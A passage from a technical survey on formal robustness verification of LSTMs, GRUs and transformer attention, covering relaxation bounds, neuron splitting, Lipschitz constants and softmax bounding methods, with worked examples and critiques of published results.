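Widening the layers does not lower the certified rate here, but adding three steps lowers it by almost 30 percentage points. Adding layers lowers the rate sharply with single planes but not with learned weights. Ryou and colleagues suspect that deeper networks give the optimiser more weights to adjust, and so more ways to complete a proof. The learned weights also help more as the perturbation grows. For the two-layer network at ε = 0.013, they raise the certified rate from 39% to 89%.

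Speech is harder to certify because the program transforms the recording before the network receives it. It applies a Fourier transform, squares the results, combines them into frequency bands and takes logarithms, and the verifier has to carry the perturbation set through every step. Most of these steps are linear and lose no precision. For the squares and logarithms, Ryou and colleagues used a pair of lines as lower and upper bounds. When they replaced these lines with plain intervals, the share of spoken digits certified with single planes fell from 86% to 61% at a perturbation of −90 decibels, and from 70% to 20% at −80. So a good share of the difficulty in certifying speech comes from the preprocessing before the LSTM.

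The digit recogniser has two LSTM layers of 32 neurons, processes an average of 14.7 steps per recording, and is 83.6% accurate. At −70 decibels, the largest perturbation tested, using learned weights certifies twice as many recordings as using single planes. A second network, with two layers of 50 neurons, distinguishes 35 spoken words with 80% accuracy. Prover certifies 75% of its correctly classified inputs at −110 decibels and 46% at −100.

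The perturbations are very small, which makes these rates less impressive than they look. The decibel scale compares the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the recording, and −100 decibels means a ratio of 1 to 100,000. Audio files commonly store each sample as a 16-bit number, whose smallest step is 1/32,768 of the largest value. Even for a recording that uses the full range, the −100 decibel certificate only covers changes of up to about a third of a step, which such a file couldn't store. At −90 decibels the limit is about one step, and at −70 about ten. The spoken-digit results therefore have some practical value, while the 35-word results mainly show that the method can handle the whole pipeline.

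The largest LSTM that Ryou and colleagues certified recognises six human activities, such as walking, from a phone's motion sensors. It has four layers of 256 neurons, or roughly two million weights, and is 88% accurate. Each input covers at most six seconds, cut into half-second windows. Combining planes with learned weights again certifies more inputs than using single planes at every perturbation size. Verification is faster than for the far smaller speech networks because the verifier has to prove only five margins positive per input, compared with 34 for the word recogniser.

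### Splitting, and why it fades with length

Prover's learned weights tighten a bound without dividing the problem. Lin and Hong divide it by splitting neurons. Their paper, from June 2026, is mostly about plain recurrent networks but includes a test on small LSTMs, with 4 to 32 hidden neurons and MNIST images spread over 1 to 7 steps. (With one step, the network sees the whole image at once and nothing recurs.)

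For each of 50 images, they raised the allowed ℓ₂ change at every step from 0.005 to 0.1, in increments of 0.001, until the linear bounds failed to certify the image. They then tried to certify it at that size by splitting neurons. They ranked the neurons with SHAP, which estimates how much each one contributes to an output, and kept the top five. They allowed 31 splits, exactly enough to split five neurons in every combination and produce 32 subproblems.

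For ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the natural place to split is zero, because each half is then a straight line. Sigmoid and tanh have no such point. If a tanh neuron ranges from −0.1 to 3, a cut at zero leaves the piece from 0 to 3 almost as hard to enclose as the whole range. For LSTMs, Lin and Hong therefore choose the cut that leaves the least total area between the new upper and lower lines. This can't increase the area, since they can always choose a cut at either end of the range, which leaves the original interval unchanged.

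The table shows how many of the failed images they rescued.

| Steps | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 16 neurons | 32 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 44 | 22 of 40 | 23 of 27 | 14 of 16 |
| 2 | 19 of 50 | 38 of 49 | 32 of 43 | 23 of 34 |
| 4 | 24 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| 7 | 11 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

Lin and Hong say the number of rescues rises up to two steps and then falls. Much of the rise is because few images fail at one step, so there are few to rescue. In the two widest networks, the share of failures rescued falls throughout, from over 80% at one step to 16% at seven.

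A rescue also shows only that the certified radius grew by at least 0.001, because the linear bounds had nearly always succeeded one increment earlier. The radius might have grown by much more, but the experiment doesn't measure this.

Splitting helps less on longer sequences because the looseness is spread over more cross terms. An LSTM with 32 neurons has 96 cross terms per step, or 672 over seven steps, and each has a gap between its bounding planes. A split narrows the range of one neuron at one step. The other neurons keep their old ranges, and each later step adds a new perturbed input and another 96 cross terms. Lin and Hong work through their candidates in time order because an early split can tighten the bounds at all later steps, but the benefit is limited.

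The verifier's work grows exponentially with the number of splits, because it must prove both halves of each one. Suppose an image processed in 4 steps needs 5 splits, and the number of splits grows in proportion to the number of steps. The verifier then faces up to 32 subproblems at 4 steps, about 1,000 at 8 steps and about a million at 16. Better rules for choosing which neurons to split reduce the starting number of splits, but the growth is still exponential. The same is true of other verifiers that split, such as GenBaB, described in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024).

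### Exact methods stop at the gates

Some verifiers for plain recurrent networks compute exactly which states the network can reach, without relaxation. Several use star sets to represent these states. A star set consists of a centre and direction vectors, with linear inequalities that limit how far one may go along each direction. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) describes star sets as a way to avoid two older problems, the very large network that results from unrolling and the errors that build up when a smaller approximation replaces the original network. A later version with sparse star sets scales better.

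Zhang and Xu's own method uses hybrid zonotopes, which add on/off variables to the usual error terms. It is exact for ReLU networks because the graph of a ReLU consists of two straight pieces, and an on/off variable can select between them. But every ReLU whose input could have either sign needs its own variable at every time step. Zhang and Xu therefore limit the number of variables and use them where relaxation would lose the most precision. If a neuron's input ranges from α < 0 to β > 0, the relaxation is a triangle of area −αβ/2, and the neurons with the largest triangles are encoded exactly. They illustrate this trade-off with a network of 10 hidden neurons over 5 steps.

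This exactness does not carry over to LSTMs or GRUs, because they multiply gates by states. The graph of such a product is curved, so no finite number of flat pieces can reproduce it. Star sets and hybrid zonotopes can still enclose the product, but they need a relaxation, as every other method does, and its gaps build up over time in the same way.

### The record on GRUs

Ko and colleagues derived bounds for GRUs in 2019 but didn't test them on one. The twelve networks in the main results table for their method, POPQORN, are all plain networks or LSTMs, and their other two experiments use LSTMs. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) lists GRUs among the networks that POPQORN covers, which could give the impression that GRUs had already been certified. Ryou and colleagues also didn't test a GRU, and Lin and Hong still list GRUs and encoder-decoder models as future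 work for their own method.

The certified GRUs came out of work on text classifiers. Du and colleagues published Cert-RNN, a zonotope verifier, in 2021. Like POPQORN, it can pick out the most sensitive word in a sentence. *RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) builds on Cert-RNN and shares two of its authors. It describes Cert-RNN as more precise and faster than POPQORN but criticises both for considering only one changed word at a time.

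The RNN-Guard paper presents its method as the first certified defence against changes to all words at once, but it was not the first verifier to handle changes to every part of an input. Ko and colleagues and Ryou and colleagues had already let every image slice change in their main experiments. The paper still has a good reason for using the larger perturbation set, since a network can withstand every change to a single word and fail when two words change together.

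RNN-Guard's technical contribution is to keep a plain interval alongside the zonotope, which tightens the bounds. Cert-RNN encloses tanh between two parallel lines, and over the range from 0 to 2 these lines allow outputs as high as 1.25, although tanh never reaches 1. RNN-Guard's interval for the same range is 0 to 0.96, and it uses whichever limits are tighter when it relaxes the next operation. Tracking the interval adds very little computation. Certifying the whole test set of about 4,800 movie reviews took around 74 seconds for each network, or about 15 milliseconds per review.

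Zhang, Du and colleagues tested GRUs and LSTMs with 32 and 64 hidden neurons on movie reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and business reviews from Yelp. They represented each word by a vector of 50 numbers and let every number in every vector change by up to 0.03, which is not the same as swapping one word for another. They also trained the networks for certification, with a penalty based on the worst output that the verifier could not rule out. The results for GRUs are below, with certified rates counted over all test inputs, including those the network gets wrong.

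| Reviews | Neurons | Accuracy, ordinary training | Certified, ordinary training | Accuracy, certified training | Certified, certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 32 | 75.5% | 0% | 73.7% | 64.6% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 64 | 75.6% | 0% | 74.7% | 65.0% |
| Yelp | 32 | 79.1% | 0% | 71.3% | 66.9% |
| Yelp | 64 | 79.6% | 0% | 73.1% | 67.7% |

A certified result for GRUs has been published and appears strong, but it depends entirely on the training. The verifier couldn't certify any reviews for ordinary GRUs, even though the smaller one still classified 47% of the Rotten Tomatoes reviews correctly under a gradient attack. Some of those reviews may have been robust, in which case the bounds were too loose to prove it.

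The special training is also much slower than ordinary training. For the smaller GRU, one pass through the Rotten Tomatoes training data takes 39 minutes instead of 8 seconds, and one pass through Yelp takes over 9 hours instead of 2 minutes.

The GRUs were easier to certify than the LSTMs. In a separate test, apparently with larger perturbations, the plain zonotope certified 17.4% of the Rotten Tomatoes reviews for the smaller GRU and 6.8% for the LSTM of the same size. Keeping the extra interval raised the GRU's figure to 17.8% and the LSTM's to 14.8%. Zhang, Du and colleagues attribute the larger gain for LSTMs to their greater number of nonlinear functions. Another likely reason is that an LSTM's cell state, unlike a GRU's state, has no fixed limit, so a loose bound on it can grow further.

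They also used a friendlier kind of GRU than the one in the previous section, with the reset gate after the weight matrix instead of before it:

uₜ = tanh(Uᵘxₜ + bᵘ + **rₜ ⊙ (Wᵘhₜ₋₁ + b′)**)

Each candidate now contains one product instead of a weighted sum of 32 or 64 products. The cell still has three cross terms per neuron, but slack from the reset gate no longer spreads to other neurons within the step. A verifier would probably do worse on the original form, and it would be useful to measure how much worse.

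A more serious problem is that some of the reported accuracies under attack are lower than the certified rates. This should never happen, because no attack within the certified radius can succeed on a certified input. Under the gradient attack, the smaller GRU trained for certification has 67.1% accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes, just above the certified 64.6%. But Zhang, Du and colleagues also ran a stronger attack that automatically searches for a good strategy, and it reduced the accuracy to 57.9%. For a plain recurrent network on a set of toxic comments, they report a certified rate of 76.4% and an accuracy of 36.6% under this attack.

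The paper describes the settings as otherwise the same, but if so, these figures cannot all be right. Either the stronger attack made larger changes than the certificate allows, or the two tests used different inputs or models, or the verifier's code is unsound. The paper's training method is probably not the cause, because the same conflict appears in its networks trained with ordinary adversarial examples. The paper does not discuss the discrepancy and presents the attack as further confirmation of the method. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is better evidence that a verifier can be run on GRUs than of how robust these GRUs are.

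Independent checks of GRU bounds are scarce. Xie and Alanwar computed interval bounds for GRUs in 2026 but left them out when they re-checked their results for rounding errors. General bounding libraries could help, because a GRU contains only sums, products, sigmoids and tanh functions, which these libraries can bound one at a time. The resulting bounds would be sound but probably loose, because this method stacks separate relaxations. Published GRU certificates from such libraries are hard to find.

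## Why is attention hard to bound?

Attention has far more cross terms than an LSTM, even though it has no gates or running state. It multiplies token vectors by one another to compute a weight for each token, then multiplies those weights by token vectors. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the first verifier for such networks and identified two difficulties. The first is cross-nonlinearity, which also occurs in gated cells, although attention adds a division to the products. The second is cross-position dependency, meaning that the output at each position depends on the input at every position, so the verifier has to track many more relations.

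### The attention equations

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the vectors for the n tokens of a sentence. The layer first computes a query, a key and a value for each token, using three matrices Q, K and V that training has fixed:

qᵢ = Qxᵢ, kᵢ = Kxᵢ, vᵢ = Vxᵢ

It then computes, for every pair of positions i and j,

sᵢⱼ = **qᵢ · kⱼ** / √d (score)

pᵢⱼ = **exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)** (weight)

zᵢ = Σⱼ **pᵢⱼ vⱼ** (output)

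Here, d is the length of the query and key vectors. The second formula is the softmax, which makes the weights for each position positive and sum to one. As before, bold type marks where both factors can vary.

A transformer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel and joins their outputs. It adds the result to the original vector, rescales the sum with layer normalization, and passes each position separately through a small feed-forward network. The next layer repeats the process with new queries, keys and values.

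Suppose the perturbation changes only one token, xᵣ. Its query, key and value are linear functions of xᵣ, so bounding them loses no precision. Most of the n² scores stay the same, and the scores that combine xᵣ with another token are linear in xᵣ because the other factor is constant. Only sᵣᵣ, the score of token r with itself, is a product of two varying vectors. But every position has a score with token r, and the softmax divides by a sum that includes it, so all n² attention weights and all n outputs change. From the second layer on, every query, key and value varies, and every score is a product of two varying vectors.

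Shi and colleagues' main models have a hidden size of 256. For a sentence of 32 tokens, each layer after the first has 32² × 256, or about 262,000, cross terms in the scores and the same number in the weighted sums. An LSTM with 256 neurons has about 25,000 cross terms over the same 32 steps.

### Planes for a product

With so many products, a verifier can't afford to search for each plane, as Ko and colleagues did with gradient descent. Fortunately it doesn't have to. An LSTM's products have a sigmoid inside them, but a query coordinate times a key coordinate is simply xy. If x lies between x⁻ and x⁺, and y between y⁻ and y⁺, then

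xy ≥ y⁻x + x⁻y − x⁻y⁻

xy ≤ y⁺x + x⁻y − x⁻y⁺

The first line comes from expanding (x − x⁻)(y − y⁻) ≥ 0 and the second from expanding (x − x⁻)(y⁺ − y) ≥ 0, as in the GRU mixing example. Shi and colleagues prove that these planes leave the least possible volume between themselves and the surface. The gap below the surface is (x − x⁻)(y − y⁻). It is zero along two edges of the rectangle, grows to the product of the two widths at the opposite corner, and averages a quarter of that product.

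There is a second pair of planes that is just as good on average, because one can start from the opposite corner. The lower plane is then

xy ≥ y⁺x + x⁺y − x⁺y⁺.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, point out that Shi and colleagues always use the same plane, although which plane is better depends on the case. If x and y both range from −1 to 1, the first lower plane gives −3 at x = y = 1, where the product is 1, while the second plane is exact there. At x = y = −1, where the product is also 1, the first plane is exact and the second gives −3.

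Keeping both planes would give a tighter bound, but the maximum of two planes is not a plane. A score that sums 64 products would have 2⁶⁴ combinations of lower planes, and later layers would multiply that number further. A verifier therefore has to choose one plane or mix the two, and newer methods differ in how they do this.

### The softmax in pieces

The softmax contains a division of two varying quantities, x/y. The corner trick doesn't work for it. With x fixed, x/y is a curve in y, so its distance to a plane can be smallest partway along an edge of the rectangle. Shi and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting the softmax into simpler steps:

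- The exponential curves upwards everywhere, so the chord between the ends of the range lies above it and any tangent lies below it.
- Adding up these lines gives linear bounds on the sum in the denominator.
- The reciprocal 1/y also curves upwards for positive y, so a chord and a tangent enclose it too.
- Each weight is then an exponential times a reciprocal, and the planes for xy apply.

For the first step to be sound, the lower limit on the denominator must stay above zero, because otherwise its reciprocal would have no upper limit. The tangent to the exponential at a point t falls to zero at t − 1 and is negative to the left of that. Shi and colleagues normally put the tangent at the middle of the range, but they move it left when needed to keep the line positive.

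After bounding the weights, the verifier uses the planes again to bound the product of the weights and the values. A single attention layer therefore stacks five relaxations: the scores, the exponential, the reciprocal, the weights and the weighted values. Du and colleagues had already found that stacking fewer relaxations gave bounds that were too loose for LSTMs.

### Two tokens

Suppose an output mixes two tokens with values 1 and 2, and both scores can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A token's weight is smallest when its score is 0 and the other is 1, which gives 1/(1 + e), or about 0.269. By symmetry, its weight is at most about 0.731.

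If the verifier treats the two weights as unrelated, the output lies between 0.269 × 1 + 0.269 × 2 = 0.81 and 0.731 × 1 + 0.731 × 2 = 2.19. As with the GRU's update gate, this range is too wide because the weights must sum to one. If the first weight is p, the second is 1 − p, so the output is p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p, which lies between 1.27 and 1.73.

Attention has one weight per token, whereas the GRU's update has only two weights. With 32 tokens and the same range of scores, bounding each weight separately with an interval would allow the weights to sum to anything from 0.38 to 2.58.

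*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proves that a softmax-weighted sum with fixed values reaches its minimum and maximum at corners of the box of scores, where every score is at one end of its range. Here the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 1.27 and 1.73, so a verifier given only the two score intervals cannot prove tighter bounds. The true range may still be narrower. If the perturbation always raises both scores by the same amount, the weights stay at one half and the output is exactly 1.5. In a real network, the values also depend on the same input as the scores. Score intervals discard both the relation between the scores and the relation between scores and values.

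Linear bounds keep some of them, but each relaxation introduces gaps. The table shows the results of applying Shi and colleagues' formulas to this example with the original score range and with a range a tenth as wide.

| How the verifier treats the weights | Scores in [0, 1] | Scores in [0.45, 0.55] |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated intervals | [0.81, 2.19] | [1.425, 1.575] |
| Shi and colleagues' lines and planes | [0.88, 4.04] | [1.471, 1.536] |
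| Exact, with independent scores | [1.27, 1.73] | [1.475, 1.525] |

For the narrow range, the linear bounds are nearly exact, while the intervals are three times as wide as necessary. For the wide range, the linear upper limit is far worse than the interval one. The linear bounds allow a single weight to reach 1.50, although no weight can exceed 1. The gap at each step grows roughly with the square of the range, and later steps multiply the gaps from earlier ones. A verifier can keep whichever limit is tighter, but for the wide range that upper limit is still 2.19, which is not much use.

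This makes it important to use the fact that the weights sum to one. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) notes that Shi and colleagues did not impose this constraint and that a later verifier did. *GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues) also argues that relaxing the exponential and the reciprocal separately ignores how the inputs of the softmax depend on one another, and that the error builds up from layer to layer. Both papers propose tighter relaxations of the softmax.

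### Layer normalization divides again

Layer normalization takes the vector at one position, subtracts the mean of its coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each coordinate by a trained constant and adds another. The subtraction is linear, so it doesn't make attention harder to bound. The division is another cross term, because the standard deviation depends on the same vector as the numerator.

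Bounds become loose when the verifier squares the coordinates to compute the standard deviation. If a coordinate might be slightly above or below the mean, the best linear lower bound on its square is zero. When many coordinates have ranges that cross the mean, the lower bound on the standard deviation is close to zero, and dividing by it gives a very large upper bound. The actual standard deviation may never come close to zero, since all the coordinates would have to reach the mean at once.

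Shi and colleagues solve this by removing the division and keeping the rest of the normalization. On Yelp reviews, this lowers the accuracy of a one-layer model from 91.7% to 91.5%. The average certified ℓ₂ radius for a change to one word's vector rises from 0.019 to 0.483.

These two radii are not on the same scale, because the standard model's word vectors are further apart, but adjusting for this makes the contrast stronger. For each sentence, Shi and colleagues also found the nearest word whose substitution changes the answer. With standard normalization, this word is at an average distance of 15.4, and the certified radius is about 0.1% of that. Without the division, the distance is 1.0 and the certified radius is 48% of it. The test covers only ten sentences, but the difference is too large to be an accident of the sample. Most later verifiers also remove the division, so they certify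 slightly modified transformers.

### Every position depends on every other

In a recurrent network, a backward pass moves through the sequence one step at a time. In a transformer, a backward pass from a single position reaches all n positions after one attention layer, and the next attention layer connects each of these to all n again.

The verifier must store these relations as matrices of coefficients, one for each pair of sub-layers (single operations such as a linear map or an activation function) and each pair of positions. With D sub-layers and n tokens, a fully backward method computes on the order of D²n² matrices, so doubling the sentence length quadruples their number.

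Shi and colleagues reduce this by propagating bounds forwards through attention and backwards through everything else. The forward pass starts with bounds on the queries, keys and values that are linear in the perturbed tokens. It propagates these bounds through the scores, the softmax and the weighted sum, and stores the resulting bounds for each position. When the verifier later works backwards from the margin, or from any neuron whose range it needs, it stops at the nearest attention layer and substitutes the stored bounds, which are already linear functions of the input.

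Between attention layers, the network processes each position separately, so the backward pass needs no matrices linking different positions. This reduces the total to the order of D²n.

Using forward passes everywhere would be faster still, but the bounds would be looser. A forward pass stores a lower and an upper linear bound for every neuron. When the next layer combines the neurons, the gap between each pair of bounds is multiplied by the absolute value of the neuron's weight, and the results are added, as in interval arithmetic. A backward pass lets positive and negative contributions cancel before the gaps are added, as it did for plain recurrent networks.

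Shi and colleagues compared the three approaches on models a quarter of the usual width, because the fully backward method was too computationally demanding for the larger ones. The table gives the running time and the average certified ℓ₂ radius for a change to one word. SST is a set of movie review sentences.

| Method | Yelp radius | Yelp seconds | SST radius | SST seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
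| Forward everywhere | 0.599 | 12.4 | 0.366 | 12.6 |
| Backward everywhere | 0.947 | 140.4 | 0.439 | 178.8 |
| Forward in attention, backward elsewhere | 0.946 | 26.0 | 0.439 | 24.3 |

The combined method is five to seven times faster and loses almost nothing, so most of the benefit of backward propagation evidently comes from the feed-forward parts.

The combined method needs fewer matrices, but it still has to relax all n² scores in every head. Each stored function also has a separate block of coefficients for every perturbed token. There are few blocks when only one or two words change, which is the case Shi and colleagues tested. If every word can change, the number of blocks grows with sentence length, so each stored function takes more memory and computation.

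### Attention and recurrence compared

Attention does have one clear advantage over recurrence, which is that errors don't compound over time steps. In an LSTM reading 32 tokens, the first token goes through 32 updates before it reaches the output, and the verifier must relax new cross terms at each one. In a three-layer transformer, the first token goes through three attention layers however long the sentence is, because adding a token widens each layer without adding more layers.

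Each layer of an attention model is much harder to bound than a single LSTM update, because it stacks more relaxations and slack at one position spreads to all the others. In an LSTM, a change to the last word can affect only the last state, whereas in an encoder it affects every position after a single layer. Decoder self-attention is slightly easier to bound because each position uses only itself and earlier positions, which removes almost half of the pairs. The bounds should therefore loosen quickly as layers are added and more slowly as words are added.

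### No global Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant gives a much simpler way to certify some networks. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that for ℓ₂ perturbations, the top class's margin over the runner-up, divided by √2·L, is a certified radius, which takes a single run of the network to compute. Linear layers, ReLU and tanh all have known constants, and multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid, though usually pessimistic, constant for the whole network.

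*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. A simple case, in which each token is a single number and the score of two tokens is their product, shows why. Suppose three tokens have values 0, R and −R. The first token's scores are all zero, so its weights are all one third and its output is zero. If the first token rises slightly above zero, its score with R goes up and its score with −R goes down, so weight moves from −R to R. The output rises at a rate of 2R²/3 + 1/3 per unit of input, which is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. With n tokens, the first of which is zero, the rate is the variance of the tokens plus 1/n, and the variance has no upper limit.

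The Lipschitz constant of attention grows with R because of the products before and after the softmax. When R is large, a small change in a token causes a large change in the scores, and moving a little weight from one token to another causes a large change in the output. The softmax itself does not cause this growth, since Nair (2025) proves in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that its Lipschitz constant is one half in every ℓp norm.

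This result rules out certifying a standard transformer with a single Lipschitz constant that covers every possible input. Certificates for a particular sentence are still possible, because the perturbation set is bounded and attention has a Lipschitz constant on any bounded set. That constant depends on how large the inputs can be. Interval and linear bounds require only the range of each neuron over the perturbation set, not a global constant.

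Layer normalization keeps the inputs of attention bounded in practice by rescaling each token to a limited size. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) show in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that the Lipschitz constant of an attention layer is then at most C√n, where n is the number of tokens and C depends on the weights and the size of the tokens. They also measured the local constant, the steepest rate of change at a given input, in BERT and GPT-2. On real text it grew roughly as n^(1/4), so a text 16 times as long had a local constant about twice as large. On inputs designed to make attention as sensitive as possible, it grew as √n.

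However, the difficulty partly moves to the normalization step. When a token's coordinates are almost equal, dividing by their standard deviation magnifies small differences. A small constant added to the variance prevents division by zero and limits the magnification, but with a typical value of 10⁻⁵, the magnification can still reach a factor of about 316. Multiplying such worst cases over many layers gives a bound that is finite but too large to be useful. Certificates of this type therefore need a redesigned form of attention, such as the one Kim and colleagues propose, which bases its scores on distances instead of dot products.

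Exact verification of transformers has a separate theoretical limit. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) prove that, for a common theoretical model of transformer encoders, no algorithm can always decide whether some input produces a given output if sentences may have any length. A certificate usually concerns one sentence of known length, and the problem is decidable when length is limited, though still NP-complete or harder. Exact verification of ordinary ReLU networks is also NP-complete. These results apply only to complete verifiers, so they don't rule out incomplete methods like Shi and colleagues'.

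## How large an attention model can be certified, and how tightly?

Verifiers have produced certificates for transformer encoders with up to 12 layers of width 512. Excluding word vectors, an encoder of that size has about 14 million weights, compared with about 85 million in the standard small version of BERT, a language model from 2018. The certificates for 12-layer encoders cover only tiny changes to a single word, and the bounds are reasonably tight only for models with one to three layers.

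### Bounds loosen with every layer

Shi and colleagues tested their verifier on sentiment classifiers with one to three layers, four attention heads and a width of 256. They chose ten correctly classified sentences of up to 32 tokens from each dataset and let one word's vector change at a time. The table shows the average certified ℓ₂ radius, along with the radius from plain interval bounds and the distance to the nearest word that changes the answer.

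| Reviews | Layers | Interval bounds | Certified radius | Nearest word | Certified ÷ nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |
| SST | 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| SST | 2 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |
| SST | 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% |

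Accuracy and the distance to the nearest word that changes the answer hardly change as layers are added, so most of the drop in the certified radius probably comes from looser bounds. The bounds may still be tighter than the last column suggests, because a point between two words could change the answer at a shorter distance than any real word does. The true radius would then be smaller than the nearest-word distance. Interval bounds are useless here, since each extra layer shrinks their radius by a factor of 300 to 1,400.

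Letting a second word change costs much less than adding a layer. With two perturbed words, the certified radius for the three-layer models is 0.035 on Yelp and 0.083 on SST, about half the one-word figures. A linear function that was equally sensitive to both words would also lose half its radius, so the second word seems to add little looseness of its own. (The sentences in this test had at most 16 tokens, which may have helped.)

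For one-layer models, the certified radii are tight enough to show which words matter. SST includes human sentiment ratings for single words, from 0 for very negative to 4 for very positive. Shi and colleagues picked the word with the smallest certified radius in each of 100 sentences, and these words' ratings averaged 0.57 away from neutral, compared with 0.47 for the words with the largest gradients. The words ranked least important averaged 0.01 away from neutral when ranked by certified radius and 0.40 when ranked by gradient. In an LSTM, a small radius may only mean that the word comes early in the sentence, but attention doesn't have this bias.

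### Errors that can cancel

*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, which represents the possible states by zonotopes instead of pairs of linear bounds. As in Cert-RNN, neurons can share error terms, each of which normally ranges from −1 to 1 independently of the others. Independent ranges suit ℓ∞ perturbations, which form a box, but not ℓ₂ perturbations, which form a ball. For a word vector with 128 coordinates, the corners of a box drawn around the ball are √128, or about 11, times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

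DeepT's multi-norm zonotopes avoid this by adding a second group of error terms that are jointly bounded in ℓ₁ or ℓ₂ norm. These terms represent the perturbed word vector exactly, so the ordinary error terms only need to cover the approximation error from later relaxations.

DeepT also rewrites the softmax. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the numerator gives

pᵢⱼ = 1 / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ − sᵢⱼ)

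which needs one multiplication fewer than the usual form and depends only on differences between scores. If a perturbation raises two scores by the same amount, they share an error term, and it cancels when the verifier subtracts them. DeepT also enforces the constraint that the weights sum to one.

For DeepT, Bonaert and colleagues report average certified radii 28 times larger than those of the best earlier method. The gain seems to depend heavily on depth. When Zhang and colleagues later evaluated their own verifier, GaLileo, they also ran DeepT and Shi and colleagues' older method on Yelp classifiers of width 128. With three layers, DeepT's ℓ₂ radius was 0.194, compared with 0.137 for Shi and colleagues' method. With six layers, it was 0.088 compared with 0.0056, or 16 times as large.

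Shared error terms probably explain this pattern. When a relaxation introduces an error in an early layer, DeepT represents that error with its own term. Every later neuron that depends on the error uses the same term, so opposite contributions can cancel. In the forward pass that the older method uses for attention, the errors can only add up. DeepT needs more time and memory, though, because every relaxation creates new error terms, and it has to merge some of them to keep their number manageable. On the three-layer model, it took 24 seconds per word, compared with 6 for the older method.

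### The softmax in one piece

GaLileo replaces the older method's chain of softmax relaxations with a single step that encloses the whole softmax between two planes. A token's weight rises with its own score and falls with every other score, so it is smallest at a known corner of the box of scores. GaLileo's lower plane starts from the true value at that corner. Its slope for each score is the smaller of the softmax's slope at the corner and its average slope along the edge of the box. This requires only two slopes per token, one for each plane.

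Zhang and colleagues report certified radii up to 2.9 times those of Shi and colleagues' method in similar time, but the formulas they print are not sound. Suppose there are two tokens, with the first score between 2 and 4 and the second between 0 and 2. The first token's weight is smallest when both scores are 2, where it is 0.5. The slope at this corner is 0.25 and the average slope along each edge is 0.19, so the lower-bounding plane uses 0.19 in both directions. Raising the first score to 4 and lowering the second to 0 each add 0.38, which gives a lower bound of 1.26. The true weight there is 0.98, and no weight can exceed 1.

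The mistake is adding the increases along separate edges as if they didn't affect one another. Once the first score has raised the weight from 0.5 to 0.88, the second can raise it only a little more. Narrower ranges make the error much smaller but don't eliminate it. GaLileo's radii therefore can't count as proofs unless its code differs from the published formulas. The error doesn't affect GaLileo's measurements of the two older verifiers.

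Wei and colleagues take a safer approach and use curves instead of planes. Their first pair of bounds keeps the exponential and the reciprocal exact wherever they curve in the right direction and replaces them with straight lines elsewhere. The second pair uses the logarithm of the weight, which is the token's score minus log Σ exp(s). Because log Σ exp(s) curves upwards everywhere, the logarithm of the weight curves downwards and can serve as its own upper bound. The verifier then has to relax only one exponential to get back to the weight.

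The table applies these formulas to two tokens with scores between 0 and 1, where the scores are equal and the true weight is 0.5. The linear bounds combine the strengths of the two older methods.

| Bounds on the weight | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Curved, exponential and reciprocal | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Curved, log-sum-exp | 0.44 | 0.56 |

Wei and colleagues prove that the log-sum-exp upper bound is always at least as tight as the other two. They prove the same for the lower bound only with two tokens. There are counterexamples with more tokens, although these seem to be uncommon. The disadvantage of curved bounds is that a verifier has to pass them to a convex optimisation solver or replace them with planes again, whereas it can substitute linear bounds backwards directly.

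### Solving the softmax exactly

When a verifier works backwards from the margin, it reaches the softmax with a fixed number cⱼ for each token, which measures how much weight on that token helps the correct class. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi noticed that the verifier then needs only the smallest possible value of the weighted average Σⱼ pⱼcⱼ, given an interval for each score, rather than bounds on every weight pⱼ. Their method, Vertex-Softmax, computes this minimum exactly.

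Write yⱼ for exp(sⱼ), so that the average is Σ cⱼyⱼ / Σ yⱼ. Now vary the score of one token i and hold the others still. If A is the sum of cⱼyⱼ over the other tokens and D is the sum of their yⱼ, the average becomes

(cᵢyᵢ + A) / (yᵢ + D)

and its derivative with respect to yᵢ is (cᵢD − A) / (yᵢ + D)². The sign of the derivative depends only on whether cᵢ is above or below A/D, the average of the other tokens. Raising the score of token i always pulls the overall average towards cᵢ, however high the score already is. The minimum over this one score is therefore at one end of its interval. Repeating the argument for each token in turn leads to a corner of the box.

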